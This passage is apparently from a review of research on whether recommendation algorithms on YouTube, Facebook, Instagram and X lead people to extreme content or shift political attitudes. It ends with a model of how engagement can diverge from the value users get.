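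The researchers had no viewing records, so they used 72 million public comments. They followed people who in 2017 had commented only on the two milder communities. Of those they could still track in 2018, about 12% commented on Alt-right videos, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on large media channels. Both groups started with no comments on Alt-right videos, so the two figures could only rise, and the gap between them matters more than the 12% itself. Roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the milder communities.

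This is good evidence that people moved, but it doesn't show that recommendations caused the move. Hosts in these communities appeared on one another's shows, and viewers could have followed a guest to that guest's own channel.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the recommendations by simulating a user who starts at a random channel and follows five recommendations at random. At the time, YouTube recommended whole channels as well as videos. Starting from the Alt-lite, the simulated user came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time through channel recommendations, but about 0.05% of the time through video recommendations. These recommendations date from May to July 2019, after YouTube had begun to change its system, while the comments go back to 2006. The study therefore can't show what YouTube was recommending when most of these people moved.

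Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev published a competing audit, *Algorithmic Extremism*, later in 2019. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), they found that the algorithm tended to favor mainstream media over radical or fringe content. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) object in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* that both audits used accounts with no watch history. Such accounts show what YouTube recommends to a viewer it knows nothing about, whereas Tufekci was describing what happens as the software learns a viewer's tastes. Ledwich and Zaitsev studied personalized recommendations in 2022 and found what Haroon and colleagues describe as moderate filter bubbles.

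*Systematic review*, a 2022 review of this literature, concluded that YouTube's recommender can lead viewers to problematic content. That doesn't mean many viewers follow those recommendations, and an audit with automated accounts can't measure how many do.

### YouTube's changes in 2019

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos containing harmful misinformation, such as claims that the earth is flat. In June it said that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by 50%, and in December it raised the figure to 70%. The 70% applies only to recommended videos from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to, as Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) note in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*.

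For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) began collecting data in October 2018. Every day for 15 months, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. Software then used each video's title, description, transcript and comments to estimate whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. In a test against human judgment, 78% of the videos the software flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

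Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and about 3% in early June 2019. Part of that drop may reflect an unusually high starting point. Conspiracy recommendations then became more common again, most clearly when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations attached to popular videos. By that measure, they were only 40% less common in early 2020 than when YouTube announced its changes.

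YouTube seems to have acted on particular channels. Ten channels that had received over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 fell to under 0.5%, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. A general loss of interest in conspiracy theories is unlikely to explain this pattern. YouTube also seemed able to keep a topic out of its recommendations, since the researchers found no recommended conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although many existed on the site.

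In late 2018, YouTube recommended many conspiracy videos to people watching the news. But Faddoul and colleagues collected these recommendations without logging in, so they can't tell whether YouTube reduced such recommendations as much for people who already watched conspiracy videos regularly.

### How people reach extreme videos

Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them. Participants installed the extension between July and December 2020, and the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the adult population. They focused on "alternative" channels, which roughly match what other researchers call anti-woke, and "extremist" channels, which roughly match the far right.

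About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Most of them watched very little. Just 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

The researchers then counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
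|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

By the strictest definition, one visit in 10,000 was a rabbit hole. That makes rabbit holes a minor part of YouTube, but 3% of American adults is still several million people. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

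Most viewers of these channels had sought them out. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos, and the equivalent figure for alternative channels was 93%. About half of the visits to each type came from outside YouTube, often from social media, but so did about 42% of visits to mainstream media channels.

Many of these viewers had also expressed hostility toward women in a survey two years earlier. The study's statistical model predicts that a person at the bottom of the scale for hostile sexism would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and a person at the top for 383 minutes. The second prediction is very uncertain, ranging from 76 to 1,933 minutes, but even the low end is far above 0.4. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after the model accounted for sexism.

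YouTube recommended extreme videos mainly to people who were already watching them. On the pages of extremist videos, 41% of recommendations were for other extremist videos. Such recommendations were very rare on the pages of mainstream news and ordinary videos.

These results fit the view that people bring their tastes to YouTube, much as Kalra concluded about toxic posts on TipTop. The results don't prove it, because a subscription may have begun with a recommendation years earlier, and the attitudes people reported in 2018 could partly have come from watching YouTube before then.

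### Bots that copy real viewers

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate what people would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. Counting how people reach extreme videos doesn't show this, so the researchers had automated accounts imitate real viewers and then follow YouTube's recommendations instead.

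1. The researchers took viewing histories of 120 videos from a panel of American desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched far-right channels. Such histories made up only about 1% of the full set.
2. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube then had the same information about all four.
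3. One bot went on to watch the real person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three took their next 60 videos from YouTube. One always played the top "Up Next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
5. The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and compared the bots.

They treat the difference between the first bot and each of the others as the part of viewing that comes from the person's own preferences:

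$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{bot}}$$

Here $y$ is the partisanship of the videos watched, and higher scores are further right. The difference was positive for all three rules, which means the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The bots' viewing also didn't become more extreme as they went on. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and when the bots subscribed to the far-right channels they watched most.

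A problem with calling this difference "preference" is that the real people were also using YouTube, so some of the videos in their histories were probably recommendations they had clicked on. Suppose a sidebar shows 30 videos, two of them extreme, and a far-right viewer clicks on those two. A bot that picks at random will look moderate by comparison, even though YouTube supplied the extreme videos. The bot that always played the top recommendation is better evidence, since it took whatever YouTube ranked highest, and it also ended up with less partisan videos. The experiment shows that someone who passively accepts YouTube's suggestions will probably drift toward the center, but not what anyone would watch on a site without recommendations.

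Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching the videos a centrist user had watched. The sidebar stopped reflecting their old habits after about 30 videos, whether they had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. The bots packed months of viewing into two or three days, so YouTube might respond differently to someone who changes habits at a normal pace.

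### An audit that found some drift

Haroon and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion using 100,000 automated accounts. They had each account watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. They then recorded the account's homepage and followed its "Up Next" recommendations for 20 steps.

To place a video on the political scale, the researchers looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known partisan accounts they followed on the left ($L$) and on the right ($R$):

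$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

The score runs from −1 for very left to +1 for very right. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. After 20 steps, the very-right accounts got about 37% more very-right videos than at the start. The very-left accounts had no comparable increase.

The videos themselves became only slightly more extreme. The average slant of the like-minded videos watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. Tufekci's description of YouTube constantly raising the stakes would require a much larger change.

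The share of recommendations from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts got at least one. With even a 2% chance at each of 20 steps, about a third of accounts would see at least one such video. The list of problematic channels was also broad. It included QAnon and white identity channels, but also socialist channels and the Intellectual Dark Web, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen as the mildest of their three communities, so a recommendation from the list could be for a popular podcast.

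This audit and the counterfactual bot study seem to disagree because they use different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues compared the recommendations with the start of the trail, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared them with what a real partisan chose to watch. YouTube can give a far-right viewer a mostly right-wing selection that is still milder than what they would pick. Both studies found little or no rise in extremity along the trail. Haroon and colleagues also found that YouTube favored the right, but Ghasemian and colleagues say the direction of any bias is still disputed.

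Their experiment, in which language models reordered YouTube's sidebar, suggests that this restraint depends on how YouTube ranks videos. For people with right-leaning histories, a conspiratorial or extreme video had a 48% chance of ranking above another video in YouTube's own sidebar. When told only to personalize, two of the three models raised that chance to 61–62%, while the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, put it at 50%. Telling the models to demote such videos lowered it to 24–43%. A recommender that simply matched people more closely to their past viewing could therefore show extreme videos more often to those who already watch them.

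### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Liu and colleagues measured people's opinions, which none of these audits did. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, each participant started with one video and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For half the participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video and two the other side. For the rest, three took the same side and one the other. Liberals and conservatives began with a video they would agree with, while moderates got a liberal or a conservative one at random. Participants answered questions about the issue a week beforehand and again afterwards, and the researchers combined the answers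 into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions barely changed, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05.

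The experiments could detect persuasion when it happened. The starting video affected opinions more than the recommendations that followed it. Some moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one, and this effect was two or three times the smallest the studies were designed to detect.

But the slanted recommendations changed people's viewing only slightly. Each person chose at most four videos, so a shift of 6 to 12 points amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video. Such a small change in viewing would probably not move opinions much, and the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from a feed that changes most of what someone watches.

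The fourth experiment, a stronger test, assigned 1,032 participants a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The researchers had to build the increasingly extreme series themselves, because in their data YouTube's real recommendations became slightly more moderate after an extreme video. That series had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the steady one. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative did affect moderates' opinions.

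Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues defend this length by noting that the median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade was 101 seconds, and that some videos of about a minute have changed opinions on immigration and welfare. This is good evidence that 23 minutes can be enough to persuade people, but it doesn't address the original claim that recommendations and tastes reinforce each other over months. The site's recommendations also didn't adapt to a participant's history. The researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, and people may hold firmer views on gun control than on a conspiracy theory they have never heard of.

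### What remains unknown

The biggest gap in the evidence is the period before 2019, when critics made the claim, because nobody can run an experiment on an algorithm that no longer exists. An earlier study by Hosseinmardi and others analyzed records of real viewing from 2016 to 2019. It found that people didn't watch more radical content as time passed or as a session went on, and that those who watched it also tended to visit similar sites outside YouTube. This counts against mass radicalization even in the period Tufekci was writing about. But the records don't include what YouTube recommended, and an average can hide a small number of people who changed a great deal.

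Those few people are hard to study. In the counterfactual bot experiment, the group with the heaviest far-right viewing came from only 17 viewing histories. An experiment on the general public would probably miss an effect on them. If recommendations moved 1% of participants by 0.3 on Liu and colleagues' scale, which would be a drastic change, the average would move by only 0.003.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that YouTube is especially popular with children and teenagers, but Chen and colleagues studied adults, and none of the other studies here reports separate results for minors.

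Recommendations may also affect which videos people make. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* argues that platforms both deliver extreme content to viewers and give creators incentives to produce it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, like nearly all research on YouTube, take the supply of videos as given. If creators become more extreme to get recommended, viewers could see more extreme videos even if the algorithm never favors the more extreme videos available.

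It is also unclear how far these findings apply to short-video feeds such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Chen and colleagues and Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied desktop browsers, where people choose from thumbnails, follow links and subscribe to channels. A short-video app plays the next clip automatically, so viewers choose less of what they watch. Liu and colleagues compare their fourth experiment to Shorts because participants couldn't pick the next video, but the experiment used a fixed series, whereas a real app adapts to every swipe. Kalra's experiment on TipTop, a similar app, covered toxic posts but didn't test whether the feed led people from moderate posts to extreme ones.

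## Whether feed algorithms change political attitudes

Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted 23 minutes and used an imitation of YouTube. Other researchers have altered people's real feeds for days or months and then asked about their politics. They found no change in political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram, and small changes on X. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they altered and which attitudes they measured.

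### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US election, Meta researchers and a group of academics changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis and took no payment, and Meta could not block the results.

As part of this project, Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in political attitudes. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%.

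*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that people in echo chambers grow more extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. The study used Facebook's software to estimate the politics of every adult American user. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side.

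The experiment had 23,377 participants. From September 24 to December 23, Facebook ranked all content from like-minded sources lower for the treatment group. Those sources supplied 36.2% of what the group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources without a clear leaning made up most of the difference, and content from the other side rose only modestly. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. They engaged with a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they still saw, much as TipTop's users shared a larger fraction of the remaining toxic posts.

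Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. None changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. The results did not vary significantly with people's ideology or with how much like-minded content they had seen before.

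Most of the posts that Facebook demoted were not about politics. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, or about 69 of every 1,000 posts. Perhaps 38 of those came from like-minded sources, so cutting such sources by a third would remove about 13 political posts. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources because they thought that a like-minded friend's posts can carry political cues even when they aren't about politics. If they are wrong, the experiment changed very little that could affect users' politics.

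Two more experiments reduced or removed content that critics had often blamed for polarization. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, reports that reducing reshared posts left political attitudes unchanged, although reshares do amplify political news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that removed political ads. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), this also had no effect on polarization or other attitudes.

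In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had emergency ranking measures in force during the chronological-feed study. If those measures kept more untrustworthy content than usual out of the algorithmic feed, they might account for part of the 68.8% rise in such content that Guess and colleagues found in the chronological feed.

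The two groups were still randomly assigned and differed only in their feeds, so the null result holds for the algorithm Meta ran that autumn. It may not hold for the one Meta runs in an ordinary month. The objection matters less for the study of like-minded sources, because both groups in that study had algorithmic feeds and any emergency measures would have affected both.

Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* offers a simpler explanation for the null results. Most people have fairly stable attitudes about things they consider important, so temporarily changing one source of information often has no measurable effect when all the others stay the same. An internal Facebook study similarly detected no change in well-being after large ranking changes, and recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead.

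### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments all removed something from people's usual feeds. On X, Gauthier and colleagues could also test the effect of switching people to the algorithmic feed, because about a quarter of the active users they recruited already used the chronological one.

The survey company YouGov recruited members of its American panel who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or chronological feed, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey about seven weeks later. The researchers measured the effect of switching the algorithm off among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the effect of switching it on among the 1,206 who had used the chronological feed.

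| Outcome (effects in SD) | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

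Positive numbers for the political attitudes mean a shift toward conservative positions. All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are.

The combined effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 25% called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

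Switching the algorithm off didn't move people back. That comparison had three times as many people, and its margin of error is small enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching the algorithm on.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt toward the two parties. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), an announcement from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. A Democrat, for example, can come to see immigration as more important without feeling any differently about being a Democrat.

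### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to changes in whom people follow. Suppose the tennis fan switches from the chronological feed to For You. The algorithm recommends a post by a political activist the fan has never heard of, and the fan follows the activist. If the fan later switches back, the algorithm's recommendations stop, but the activist's posts keep appearing because the fan still follows the account.

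To see what the algorithm promotes, the researchers paid some participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. A language model then classified the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
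| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds, probably because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. The algorithm added two or three conservative posts per hundred. It had a much bigger effect on news outlets, cutting their share by more than half.

The researchers also checked whom people followed after the experiment. Of those who had switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it on did not increase follows of liberal accounts. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

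The survey averages fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on answered much like those who had used it all along. On a 0-to-100 score for sharing Republican policy priorities, they averaged 42.5, compared with 43.3 for the long-term users and 37.8 for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The pattern was similar for the questions about Trump and Zelensky. The comparison with long-term users isn't randomized, however, because people had ended up on their original feeds for their own reasons.

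The evidence about followed accounts is weaker than the evidence about opinions. It comes from 556 people, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. The researchers also didn't randomize whom people followed, so they can't show that the new accounts caused the change in opinion.

The asymmetry may also arise because people who prefer a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. They were somewhat older than the algorithm's users, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

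It is also puzzling that users' views did not shift in proportion to the extra conservative content they saw. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but their views hardly changed. It raised that share only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, who seem to account for most of the shift. The researchers suggest that Republicans and independents may have been more receptive to the content. Posts from activists may also have mattered more than the overall balance, since the algorithm especially promoted activists from each user's own side. The sample is too small to settle this.

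The experiment also does not show why the algorithm favored conservative posts. It took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues say such effects may depend on an owner's preferences. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gives another explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He argues that the algorithm promotes whatever gets engagement, which in this setting happened to be conservative content.

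Two facts support his view. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. An earlier study also found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content well before Musk owned it. If Quattrociocchi is right, the same kind of algorithm could push people to the left in another country or another year. X has also rewritten its ranking software since 2023, so its algorithm may no longer have the same effect even in the United States.

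### Reranking the posts

Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. Researchers can isolate the effect of one kind of content by leaving the algorithm on and reordering the posts it delivers.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and reranked them in users' feeds. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, this changed affective polarization by about 2 degrees on the feeling thermometer. Gauthier and colleagues, whose own experiment had no effect on affective polarization, cite this result as evidence that a feed designed to change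 it can do so.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects last and whether other changes to the feed can produce them. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms. Judges chose three entries, and the organizers added two of their own. They recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer, and 9,386 of them kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension changed people's feeds on all three platforms for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025.

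The main outcome was an index of affective polarization that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party.

| Change to the feed | Effect on polarization index (SD) |
|---|---|
| Add news from reliable, politically balanced outlets | −0.044* |
| Raise constructive posts and lower hostile ones | −0.042* |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 |
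| Raise constructive posts only | −0.015 |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties would value | −0.011 |
| All five combined | −0.027* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

All five estimates point toward less polarization, but they are tiny. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. That result alone falls just short of conventional statistical significance, so the evidence for an effect depends on the combined index.

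The researchers found no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party and support for political violence. Even the feed with extra news didn't make people better informed. People became slightly more trusting of others in general, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. They also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

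A platform might not lose much engagement by making such changes. Across the five versions, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

The effects may be small partly because the extension changed little of what people saw. Participants averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day using the three sites on their computers, and the extension couldn't change the feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because users would influence one another and the people who write posts would adapt, but their experiment can't test this.

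Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but the researchers found no sign that the new feeds had made people more or less likely to drop out. The result is close to that of Piccardi and colleagues, who used a different method. It seems reasonable to conclude that reranking can slightly reduce hostility between the parties. A reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of the long-run increase in the United States and leaves almost all of the gap in place.

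### Following creators whom researchers chose

If feeds barely change political attitudes, the posts themselves may be unpersuasive. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How social media creators shape mass politics* by choosing the content themselves. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five new creators, people who build an audience by posting their own videos.

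Some participants got progressive political commentators. Others got creators who mostly made videos about topics like food or fashion but occasionally explained a policy issue from a progressive point of view. A comparison group got creators who almost never mentioned politics. To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some of them $20 for passing a quiz every two weeks. The quizzes asked about non-political details, so they didn't teach the political content.

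The main results are for people offered quiz money, who watched roughly 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Around the election, those who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 SD to the left of the group with non-political creators, an effect of following them. In January, people who had followed progressive creators were still about 10 percentage points more inclined to donate to liberal causes over conservative ones. The political commentators had a clearer effect than the other progressive creators on opinions of the parties and candidates, and their followers were several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Neither kind of creator made people more likely to vote.

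The mostly non-political creators moved policy views about as much as the commentators did, even though only about 20% of their videos touched on politics, compared with 77% of the commentators' videos. If participants watched a typical selection, about a dozen political videos over four months produced this effect. Participants rated these creators as more trustworthy, which may explain why each political video seemed to have a larger effect.

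Participants who followed the non-political creators became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes led these fairly liberal young people to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. That would fit the result on X, but the researchers detected no change in the political lean of people's feeds, so this explanation remains a guess. Because this comparison group moved right, only part of the 0.1 SD difference comes from the progressive groups moving left.

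This experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of ordinary social media content can change people's policy views. It is weaker evidence about recommender systems, because researchers picked the creators and paid people for their attention. When the researchers recommended creators without offering money, people watched them only slightly more than they otherwise would have. Managers of a program that supported many of the creators helped design the study, although only the academics handled the data.

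### Why the experiments disagree

X shows far more politics than Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The two teams classified posts differently, but that can't account for such a large gap. Reordering a feed that is half politics affects far more political posts than reordering one that has little.

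The Prosocial Ranking Challenge provides weak evidence in the same direction. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the effect on polarization fell from 0.027 to 0.015 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But the remaining sample was about half as large, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the switch probably matters too. The Facebook and Instagram users who tried a chronological feed had already been using the algorithmic one, as had the X users who switched the algorithm off. Neither group's attitudes changed. Kalra's survey on TipTop also tested the loss of a personalized feed and found no effect on political attitudes. Chmel and colleagues note that in other studies, starting to use social media had larger political effects than stopping.

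Other experiments had people leave Facebook, which removes the accounts they follow along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, leaving appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect didn't meet the threshold that experiment's researchers had set in advance.

Some of the findings only appear to conflict, because the researchers measured different things. The algorithm on X shifted opinions toward conservative positions. If a feed moved Democrats and Republicans the same way by the same amount, the gap between them would stay the same, and a measure of polarization would not change. Feelings toward the parties changed only when researchers targeted content that seemed likely to affect those feelings, such as hostile posts. A chronological feed is a much less targeted change. On Facebook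 it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and those effects may have partly canceled out.

The Facebook results are also compatible with very small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect less than a quarter of that size.

Longer experiments have not consistently found larger effects. Ten days of reranking changed thermometer ratings by about 2 degrees, and several months changed them by about 1.5. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect fades, but they give no sign that it grows. A seven-week experiment on X shifted opinions, while three months without the algorithm had no detectable effect on Facebook. The years people spent with an algorithmic feed before an experiment may matter more than the weeks they spend in it.

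The strongest test of that idea would be to switch an algorithm on for people who have never used one, on a platform other than X. Gauthier and colleagues call for more evidence of this kind, but it is hard to get because most people on the large platforms have used an algorithmic feed for years.

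## Time spent, self-control and regret

Feeds change how long people use an app much more reliably than they change political attitudes. On TipTop, for example, the random feed cut time on the app by about a third. But that drop doesn't show whether people enjoyed the lost time or would rather have spent it asleep.

### Why a longer session can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips, or may have hoped the host would move the bowl out of reach. A host who sees only how fast the chips disappear can't tell which, and may make things worse by refilling the bowl, even if the refill is meant kindly.

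Their model gives each user two selves. The deliberate self thinks ahead, and the impulsive self just reacts to the latest item. Four numbers describe a session:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self.
- $W$ is what the same time would be worth away from the app.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

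The impulsive self acts first, so a session can continue after the deliberate self has had enough. It ends when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The expected number of items and their expected net value are

$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing and loses $W$ with every item. If the total value would be negative, the deliberate self foresees this and doesn't open the app.

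Suppose the tennis fan gets a value of 3 from each clip, could get 1 from doing something else, and has a 50% chance of wanting another clip after each one. The platform then makes its clips more moreish without making them any better:

| Moreishness ($p$) | Clips watched | Value to the fan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Engagement triples while the value falls to zero. Above 0.8 the fan quits, and a company that had seen only rising engagement loses one of its heaviest users.

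The platform could also have gotten the fan to watch six clips by holding their real interest for longer. With $p$ at 0 and $q$ at 5/6, the fan again watches six clips, but they are worth 12. The session record is the same length in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, the engaging content must be more moreish, or keep the deliberate self interested for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without a lapse of self-control, for example when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because no short one is available. If $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while $v$ falls from 3 to 1.5, the fan watches twice as many clips and gets half the value, even with $p$ at 0.

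Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping videos are often better. If each clip's value were $3 + p$, the total value would rise slightly until $p$ reached about 0.29, then fall.

A company could learn more by asking users how long they had wanted to stay and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. Return visits are also informative, because in this model the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. That is a point in favor of Kuaishou's system, which tries to shorten the gap between visits. But a return visit only indicates that the user expects to gain something. At a moreishness of 0.75, the fan still comes back even though the visit provides only a quarter of the original value.

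The model assumes that people accurately predict how they will behave and that using the app doesn't change what they want later. It therefore doesn't account for habits or for people who underestimate how long they will scroll.

### How much use comes from poor self-control

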